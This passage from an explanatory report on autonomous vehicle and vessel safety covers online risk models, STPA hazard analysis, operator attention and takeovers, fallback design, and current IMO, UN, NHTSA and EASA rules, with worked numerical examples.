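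The last stage converts the network into an online risk model, which recalculates the risk during the voyage. Designers have to decide which inputs sensors can measure, which must come from past data or experts, and how often to update each one. For example, traffic density needs frequent updates, while the equipment's quality rating might stay fixed for the whole trip.

The small network for the underwater vehicle can show how an update works. Suppose operators answer a routine message within ten seconds 90% of the time when their awareness is adequate and 40% of the time when it is not. Today the operator does not answer. The probability that her awareness is adequate falls from 70% to

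(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 28%.

Replacing 70% with this figure raises the risk of loss from 1.1% to 2.2%, although nothing has yet gone wrong with the vehicle. If an anomaly then occurs, the risk rises to about 45%, because the first factor in the calculation changes from 0.05 to 1.

The ship's software could also run the risk model alongside a simulation of the voyage and compare the predicted risk of different courses. Related models for vehicles under ice include those in *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs* (Bremnes, Thieme and colleagues, 2020) and *Online risk modeling of autonomous marine systems* (2023), which builds on STPA. *Evaluating the effect of risk metrics for supporting operational decision-making* (Kristensen, Maidana and colleagues, 2025) examines which risk measures a surface vehicle can use in its own decisions.

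An online risk model can miss the same hazards as the sensors that supply its data. If the classifier confidently labels a child on an inflatable mattress as a buoy, the model may estimate a low risk. Designers can reduce this problem by treating sensor readings as uncertain evidence, which is one aim of the framework in Yang's doctoral thesis, *Methods and models for analyzing and controlling the safety in operations* (2023). But the model still needs a realistic estimate of how often the classifier misidentifies unfamiliar objects.

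### Do the methods find the right hazards?

Leveson and Thomas report that in all of the many comparisons they know of, STPA found every scenario that older methods found, plus many more, at much lower cost. This is a strong case for STPA if they are right, but Leveson developed the method, and some of the extra scenarios may be false alarms that waste engineers' time.

McCormack and Read, in *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, compared STPA and three other methods with a benchmark analysis of an invented workplace, counting both hits and false alarms. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the best overall score. However, only one analyst applied each method, so STPA's results may reflect its analyst's skill rather than the method itself. Other research has found only weak to moderate reliability and validity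 for STPA and two similar methods.

A comparison closer to autonomous vehicles also favours STPA, but less strongly. Yang and Utne (2022), in *Towards an online risk model for autonomous marine systems (AMS)*, applied three methods to an underwater vehicle working under ice. They found STPA a good basis for an online risk model, especially because it handles interactions between system and software failures, but recommended the two older methods as complements, partly because of the changing role of human operators.

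Using several analysts can also help find more hazards. *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation* tested a different method and found that individual participants performed poorly against an expert analysis, but their pooled results were significantly better. If each analyst independently found 40% of the hazards, five together would find 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. In practice they would find fewer, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same hazards.

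*STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal way to write scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. This should reduce omissions within the control structure, but it can do little about anything missing from the diagram. For example, it would have done little to help an analyst of the Washington ferries who had left out the rental cars' anti-theft devices.

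### Can anyone trust the numbers?

Existing risk models are little help with autonomous ships. In *Assessing Ship Risk Model Applicability to Marine Autonomous Surface Ships*, Thieme, Utne and Haugen assessed 64 models of collisions and groundings against nine criteria, including how the models handled software and communication. Only ten models met six or more criteria, and none was suitable for direct use. New models are therefore needed, and they depend heavily on expert judgement, at least until these ships have much more operating experience.

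A good argument for building such a network is that a company has to decide how to spend its safety budget anyway. The network makes the experts' assumptions visible, so others can challenge them. It can also rank the options even if its estimate of the absolute risk is wrong, although that ranking may depend on a guess too.

In the underwater vehicle example, suppose the company can afford either to halve the number of anomalies or to raise the chance of adequate awareness from 70% to 90%. The table shows the resulting risk of loss for three estimates of how often recovery fails when awareness is inadequate.

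| Failed recoveries with inadequate awareness | No change | Half as many anomalies | Better awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.63% | 0.31% | 0.38% |
| 60% | 1.08% | 0.54% | 0.53% |
| 90% | 1.53% | 0.76% | 0.68% |

Both measures help in every row, but fewer anomalies is the better choice at 30%, better awareness is at 90%, and the two are nearly equal at 60%. If the experts can't agree whether the figure is nearer 30% or 90%, the company can't use the model to decide which measure to buy, but it can use it to identify which number to investigate first.

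Analysts have done little to check these models against real accidents. Utne and colleagues did not test theirs, because they wanted to show the link between STPA and the network. Thieme and Utne compared their model's structure with earlier research and checked that its results changed in the expected direction, but they say they lacked the data to test its numerical predictions. The one aborted mission in their laboratory's logs had no report on its circumstances.

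Testing a model by waiting for accidents would be slow and expensive. The chance of completing 100 missions without a loss is 34% if the true risk of loss is 1.1% per mission, and 59% if it is 0.5%. A hundred safe missions would barely help an analyst decide between the two estimates.

She can test the parts of the model much sooner. If anomalies occur on 5% of missions, she would expect about five in those 100, enough to expose a badly wrong estimate. She could also stage anomalies in a simulator, ask operators what they know before each one, and count how often they recover. Thieme and Utne recommend simulator studies for this reason. These tests would give her evidence for the 70%, 5% and 60% in the example, although operators who expect a test may be more alert than operators six hours into a routine survey.

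## What reduces these risks, and what do regulators require?

Most remedies for these hazards address only one cause, so a ferry company has to know which problem it has before it pays for a solution. Several remedies also add an alarm, a task or another change of control, which can itself go wrong.

### Narrower operating limits

A narrower operational design domain simplifies the mission. If the harbour ferry may run in four kinds of weather and three levels of traffic, by day or night, its engineers have 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations to test. If the company allows only clear weather and daylight, 3 combinations remain, and the ferry avoids the conditions in which its camera is weakest.

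The evidence for such limits is good but indirect. Waymo's low crash rate comes from cities without appreciable snowfall and excludes freeways. It shows that software can drive well within limits, but not how much of the low rate is due to the limits rather than the software.

Every limit also creates a boundary that a person or system must detect, and crossing it usually means a change of control. Suppose the ferry must hand over to its skipper whenever visibility drops below 1 kilometre. In patchy fog, visibility might cross that line six times in one trip, so she would have to take over three times and could be wrong each time about who is steering. Designers can reduce the number of changes by letting the software resume only when visibility is above 1.5 kilometres, but she then has to steer for longer.

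### Displays that show mode, intention and doubt

A better display addresses weak feedback and mode confusion. The ferry's screen could show in large letters that the boat is following its search track, draw its planned path for the next minute, and mark uncertain detections. A skipper who sees the planned path can intervene before the boat turns.

Displays can also help someone returning from a break. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines a proposal to let one airline pilot fly alone in cruise while the other sleeps. It recommends that the aircraft show the returning pilot how important readings changed during her rest, because she could not tell what had been happening from current values alone. In one of the project's simulator experiments, crews who had to end such a rest early found it hard to work as a team again. The experimenters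 had given them no briefing procedure, so the result supports the need for such a display but doesn't test one.

Software that displays its confidence in each identification can save an operator a lot of checking. Suppose the ferry's software makes 10 errors in 10,000 identifications, and marks 100 as doubtful, including 8 of the errors. At five seconds per check, an operator needs about 8 minutes to check the doubtful ones, compared with nearly 14 hours for all of them. But she will probably look less carefully at the other 9,900, which include 2 errors. If the software reports high confidence when it meets something unfamiliar, as with the child on an inflatable mattress, most of the errors may be in the group she checks less carefully.

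More information can also distract, as the display of predicted busy periods did in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

### Keeping people active

Giving a person part of the work addresses passive processing and, on a long watch, declining vigilance. The moving-boxes experiment supports having people help carry out a plan, but not having them queue up future tasks. A ferry company would therefore do better to let the skipper handle the throttle than to have her plan tomorrow's timetable.

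The division of work can also change during a mission. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Tristan Endsley and Clark, 2025) discusses a system that would give tasks back to a person as her awareness declined, to re-engage her. If her awareness fell critically low, the system might instead take tasks away, because she would be likely to make mistakes.

The idea is reasonable, but it needs a reliable estimate of awareness. A system that rates very low awareness as a mild lapse would give more work to a skipper who has already lost track of the situation. Each transfer of tasks also changes the mode, so a scheme meant to keep the skipper informed could leave her unsure which tasks are hers.

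### Monitoring the operator's attention

Attention monitors address lapses of vigilance and excessive trust. The simplest ones detect drowsiness or check where a driver is looking. In 2026, the UN forum that writes international vehicle rules voted 35 to none to adopt a regulation on systems that detect signs of fatigue and warn the driver, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026).

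Where a person looks is weak evidence of what they understand, since the officer of the watch on the Manawanui could have looked straight at the thruster display and still believed the thrusters had failed. Smith and colleagues tested whether a wider set of bodily signals could show what a person knows. They fitted 31 people, aged 20 to 38, with sensors for brain activity, blood oxygen in the front of the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweat.

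The participants spent 24 minutes on a simulated flying task in which they watched dials, answered radio calls, balanced fuel between tanks and took over whenever an autopilot failed. The simulation froze 12 times at unpredictable moments. Each time, participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each of the three levels of awareness. For example, they might report whether a pump was on (perception), whether a tank was filling or emptying (comprehension) and whether it would fall below its limit within 30 seconds (projection).

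The researchers then used the signals to predict the scores and tested the predictions on data that the models had not seen. They measured success with Q², which compares a model's errors with those of someone who always guesses the average score:

Q² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from guessing the average).

Q² is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for one that does no better than guessing the average. The last column of the table shows the square root of 1 − Q², which is the model's typical error relative to that of guessing.

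| What the model predicted | Q² | Typical error compared with guessing the average |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 7% smaller |
| Comprehension | 0.00 | No smaller |
| Projection | 0.26 | 14% smaller |
| Total score | 0.36 | 20% smaller |

Smith and colleagues conclude that the signals carry useful information about all three levels of situation awareness, because the models did better than ones built on shuffled data. Beating shuffled data is a low standard for comprehension, where the model did no better than guessing the average. Comprehension is also the level that matters most in mode confusion. For example, the Manawanui crew noticed that the ship was not turning but misunderstood why.

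The small number of questions may explain part of the weakness. Someone who knows 75% of the answers will have a typical sampling error of 18 percentage points on six yes-or-no questions and 10 points on 18, which may partly explain why the total score was easiest to predict. Even so, an error 20% smaller than that of guesswork is too large for a system that decides whether a particular operator is fit to take over. The study supports further research more than it supports fitting such sensors on a ship's bridge.

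False alarms can be a problem even with a much more accurate monitor. If an operator is inattentive at 20 of every 1,000 checks, a monitor that catches 90% of these lapses but gives a false alarm at 5% of the other checks will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones. The operator may then learn to ignore it. People may also object to being monitored. Rutten and colleagues expect pilots to reject equipment that is physically intrusive or collects more personal data.

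### Practice for takeovers

Practice counters the loss of skill and can reduce surprise. The French investigators found that the pilots of Air France 447 had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. That gap clearly mattered, though nobody can know whether training would have saved the aircraft. Rutten and colleagues expect existing flight simulators to be suitable for practising handovers and emergencies with one pilot resting.

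Simulators can also reveal procedures that people won't follow. The single-pilot proposal required a pilot who had just woken to stay out of the work for a period, because people think badly just after sleep. Most participants had trouble following this rule when something went wrong, and it seemed especially unrealistic when that pilot was the captain. More practice might not solve this, since a captain may reasonably want to help in an emergency.

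Practice in normal service can have a cost that simulator training avoids. Suppose the ferry's automation fails on 1 crossing in 10,000 and the skipper fails to recover in 30% of those cases, which gives 30 accidents per million crossings. When she steers by hand throughout, there are 50 per million. If she steers every tenth crossing by hand and the practice cuts failed takeovers to 20%, the total is

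0.9 × 100 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 50 = 23 accidents per million crossings.

The practice is then worthwhile, but if it cuts failed takeovers only to 29%, the total rises to about 31. Simulator training doesn't put passengers at risk, but it can cover only the faults its designers have thought of.

### Control that responds to estimated risk

Control software can slow a vessel down before anyone needs to take over. If the ferry's software takes t seconds to respond and the boat slows at a rate a, its stopping distance at speed v is vt + v²/(2a). Setting this equal to R, the distance at which the camera can detect a swimmer, and solving for v gives the highest speed from which the ferry can stop in time:

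v = a × (√(t² + 2R/a) − t).

The ferry takes 2 seconds to respond and decelerates at 0.2 metres per second squared, so its speed limit is 2.5 metres per second if the camera can detect a swimmer at 20 metres, and 1.6 metres per second if it can do so only at 10 metres. The software can apply such a rule continuously as the waves rise.

Researchers in Trondheim have put a risk model inside a ship's control system. *Risk-Based Control of Autonomous Surface Ship* (Johansen, 2024) describes a supervisory risk controller that combines measurements from the ship with a Bayesian network built using STPA. Existing control systems are good at saving time and fuel but often cannot assess safety, so they have no basis for weighing time and fuel against safety.

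In an invented example of such a choice, a collision costs $1 million, slowing to half speed costs $30 in delay, and having an operator ashore steer costs $40 in the operator's time. If the chance of a collision at half speed in fog is 1 in 5,000, the expected cost of that option is $200 for collisions plus $30 for delay, or $230. The table gives the expected cost of each option in three situations.

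| Situation | Full speed | Half speed | Operator steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, operator following events | $100 | **$50** | $65 |
| Fog, operator following events | $1,000 | $230 | **$140** |
| Fog, operator busy with another ferry | $1,000 | **$230** | $540 |

In fog, the best option depends on how well the operator understands the situation. If the controller always handed over when risk is high, it would be wrong in the last row, because the hardest part of the trip would go to an operator who has not been following it. A paper by Johansen and Utne in the Trondheim thesis covers this kind of collaboration between people and autonomous ships.

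Johansen concludes that the controller can handle a wider range of challenges than existing systems. That conclusion is about the controller's decisions, and only experience with ships in service could show how much those decisions reduce accidents. The controller also depends on its sensors and estimates. If it underestimates the chance of a collision at full speed in fog by a factor of ten, it will calculate the cost of that option as $100 instead of $1,000 and choose it over the two safer ones. Frequent changes of speed could also make the ferry harder for the crews of other boats to predict.

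### Should a person be the fallback?

A system that reaches its limits can hand control to a person or bring itself to a safe state. Many current systems do some of both, but designers disagree about which should come first.

The best case for keeping a person comes from airliners, where a second pilot can notice that the other is incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues cite a simulation study in which pilots took an average of 90 seconds to do so. A fellow pilot can see sweating, closing eyes or a change of skin colour, notice an illogical input, and ask a question. Cameras, eye trackers, heart-rate sensors and brain sensors are not yet accurate enough to match this. Software that looks for illogical inputs would be slow to detect incapacitation in cruise, because even a healthy pilot may not need to touch the controls for a long time.

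The second pilot also checks the first one's work. Software can do this for some predictable tasks, but Rutten and colleagues found no technical or procedural replacement for cross-checking as a whole. Pilots can check their own work, but a pilot who has misread a number may well misread it again.

A second person helps most when they assess the situation independently. The co-pilots of Air France 447 and the officers who joined the bridge of the Manawanui did not correct the first mistake in time. These accidents weaken the claim that adding another person makes an operation safe, but they don't show how often second pilots prevent accidents, because successful corrections are rarely investigated.

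The case for designing without a human fallback is strongest for cars. A driver who is allowed to read or watch a film needs many seconds to understand the road again, and the more reliable the car is, the less practice she gets. She may also not respond at all, perhaps because she is asleep or ill, so the car needs an automatic safe stop anyway. If that stop works well, a hurried takeover may only make things worse.

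The safer choice between an automatic stop and a driver takeover can change during a trip. Suppose a takeover with a few seconds' warning leads to an injury once in 500 times. If an automatic stop on the hard shoulder does so once in 2,000 times, the car should stop by itself. If the car can only stop in a live motorway lane, where stopping leads to an injury once in 100 times, it should alert the driver to take over.

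When a vehicle can stop safely, it is better for it to stop before asking for help, because the person who answers then has time to understand the scene. Waymo's cars often work this way, and their crash record shows that cars can be safe with no one in the driver's seat. Designing without a fallback driver removes the need for a rapid takeover, but the cars still rely on remote assistants, and during the San Francisco power cut too many cars waited for help at once.

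An airliner cannot pull over and stop when something fails. Until aircraft can land themselves safely after a wide range of failures, the case for keeping a second pilot is stronger than the case for flying with one. But a sleeping pilot is a poor immediate fallback, because grogginess after waking can last up to 35 minutes. Air France 447 hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after its autopilot disconnected.

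### Ships: a voluntary code

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous and remotely operated ships in May 2026. The code took effect on 1 July, but countries do not have to apply it. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), it expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. In the meantime, IMO plans to gather experience with the voluntary code.

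The code applies to cargo ships, and the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) gives a minimum size of 500 gross tonnage. The harbour ferry is outside the code's scope because it carries passengers, and it is probably far too small as well.

The code sets goals for ships and allows different ways to reach them. An autonomous cargo ship must be as safe as a conventional one and meet requirements for navigation, communications, fire safety, and search and rescue. The code strongly emphasizes risk assessment, in which a ship's designers would have to justify its operating limits.

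The master keeps overall responsibility at all times, even when she is ashore in a remote operations centre, but she may lack information there that she would have had on the bridge. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that a ship's flag state "may" consider the existing international standards for seafarers' training and watchkeeping when it assigns roles in such a centre, so the state is not obliged to use them. IMO's announcement gives no limit on how many ships one person may supervise or how long she may take to respond.

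### Cars: the UN regulations

The UN's vehicle forum voted in June 2026 for two parallel sets of rules on automated driving, for countries with different legal systems. One is a global technical regulation, which is binding only in countries that have adopted it into their own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country may adopt all or part of the regulation, and must give the forum written reasons if it finds that it cannot.

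The other, UN Regulation 185, would let countries recognise one another's vehicle approvals. It is legally still a draft, despite some announcements that the forum has adopted it. The United Nations (2026) notified the parties on 30 July 2026 that the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. If too few object, it will enter into force on the day it is adopted, around the end of January 2027.

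Both sets of rules cover systems that do all the driving within their limits. Driver assistance falls under separate rules, published on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database. Under those rules, such systems support the driver but never replace her, so she must keep paying attention however well the car is driving.

*The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two kinds of automated driving under the new rules. In one, a person must be ready to take over, and the system must check that they are ready before it transfers control. If they don't respond, the car must bring itself to a stable, safe state. The other kind has no such person. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles similarly leave out driver-availability monitoring, according to EUR-Lex, since there is no driver to monitor.

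The drafters have left some of the differences between these two kinds for later. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an April 2026 recommendation by experts to delete an explanation of how each kind would reach a safe state, because their group had not fully explored the matter. The rules therefore also leave the dispute over the human fallback unresolved.

Within its operational design domain, a system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. This is a sensible aim, but it is hard to tell whether a system meets it without a crash rate for such drivers. So the regulations rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after release, as the forum's Japanese delegate explained (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Manufacturers must also show that their simulations and other tests are credible (UN News,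 2026).

### Cars: US crash reports and recalls

The United States relies more on finding defects after vehicles are on the road. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2026) describes an order, first issued in 2021 and since amended, that binds 106 named companies. They must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. This rule covers both driver assistance and automated driving.

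For automated driving, companies must also report any crash after which a vehicle needs towing, and send monthly reports of some less serious crashes. NHTSA requires more reporting for automated driving than for driver assistance because automated driving systems have more control over the vehicle. But many of the hazards of divided attention arise with driver assistance, and companies need not report a driver-assistance crash that wrecks the car if no airbag deploys and no one is injured.

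A crash counts for reporting if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so a company cannot leave out a crash because its software switched off a second before impact. The rule does not cover some crashes that follow bad takeovers, such as when a driver who has not yet stabilised the car loses control 35 seconds after taking over.

The reports are one of NHTSA's main sources of information about possible defects. If a defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles, which can mean sending out a software update. The order sets no operating limits and no standard for a driver's or remote operator's awareness. It also requires reports only of crashes, so it does not cover a Waymo car that drives past a school bus without hitting anyone, or hundreds of cars waiting at dark traffic signals.

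The White House budget office must periodically approve the order's paperwork. It last gave a three-year approval in March 2023, which NHTSA later asked it to reinstate. NHTSA expects the amended order to save companies 5,639 hours of work a year, partly because they no longer have to report months without crashes.

### Airliners: one pilot in cruise

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires two pilots on commercial aeroplanes with more than nine passenger seats, and on all commercial turbojets. Aircraft manufacturers proposed that one pilot fly alone for 120 to 150 minutes of the cruise while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned research on whether this could be as safe as current operations.

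In June 2025, Rutten and colleagues concluded that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main concerns were detecting an incapacitated pilot, replacing cross-checks and the effects of waking up. They did not have details of all the technology that manufacturers plan to use, so the finding does not prove that the idea is unsafe. Those who want to change a system that already works well still have to show that the change would be as safe.

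The proposal would allow single-pilot cruise only when the autopilot is on and the crew foresees no weather, airspace problem or failure that would require them to end it early. These conditions reduce the number of emergencies but can't rule them out. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at around one in a million. If that figure is per flight hour, ten million hours of single-pilot cruise would include about ten cases.

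Toilet breaks are another problem. Healthy pilots go slightly more than two hours between them on average, which is about the length of the proposed period, and the pilot flying would not be allowed to leave the seat. If she had to go before her colleague was fully awake, the only pilot at the controls would be groggy. Current rules avoid much of this problem by limiting short rests to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes of recovery.

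EASA concluded that it needs more research and new technology before it can recommend single-pilot operations (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). According to FLYING's *EASA Pauses Single-Pilot Research*, progress will depend on "smart cockpits" that automate more functions and monitor the crew. For now, the two-pilot requirement stays in force.

| Rules | Legal status | Operator awareness | Operating limits |
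|---|---|---|---|
| IMO code for cargo ships | Voluntary since 1 July 2026; binding version expected in 2032 | Master responsible even ashore; training standards for remote staff left to flag states | Justified through risk assessment |
| UN Regulation 185 on automated driving | Draft until about the end of January 2027 | System checks that any fallback user is ready | As safe as a competent driver within its own domain |
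| US crash-reporting order | Binds the companies it names | No standard | None |
| EASA rules for airliners | Two pilots required; single-pilot cruise still under study | Each pilot checks the other | Proposed period only with autopilot on and no foreseen problems |

### What the rules leave to the safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, says the UN rules emphasise this approach instead of a single measure of performance. It suits autonomous systems because their hazards depend heavily on the mission, and a regulator could learn little about a ferry from a fixed test for a city taxi.

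Suppose the ferry company claims that its operator ashore can always take over before a collision. It cites simulator trials in which 95% of takeovers took less than 20 seconds. But a kayak 60 metres away and closing at 3 metres per second leaves only 20 seconds, which would not have been enough for the other 5%. The company could fix this by detecting kayaks sooner, slowing the ferry or having it stop without waiting for the operator. Writing out the argument lets a reviewer find the gap before there is a collision.

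Regulators appear to leave much of what went wrong in earlier accidents to such arguments. The rules for ships and cars require human oversight or safe interaction with users, but the official summaries give no figure for how many vehicles one remote operator may supervise, or how many calls for help a control room must handle at once. A company also has to work out what a safe stop is in each situation, and how the software will detect that it has left its domain or met an object unlike anything in its training. The same argument should cover what happens when an operator gives a wrong answer to a query from a vehicle.

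A manufacturer may analyse one vehicle at a time and so miss shared failures, such as hundreds of taxis waiting for help at once. A good safety argument for last year's software may also not hold after an update, and one for an afternoon crossing may not hold for a night search.

The company that writes a safety case also wants to sell or run the system, and can choose favourable assumptions without meaning to deceive. Audits and monitoring after release, both part of the UN rules, give regulators some protection against this. They work best if the company has stated in advance what would prove the safety case wrong, such as more than 1 takeover in 1,000 taking longer than 20 seconds.

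Regulators may fill some of these gaps. A paper NHTSA submitted to the UN drafting group in October 2026 lists possible chapters on remote assistance, work zones and interactions with emergency responders, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Waymo has had trouble in all three areas.
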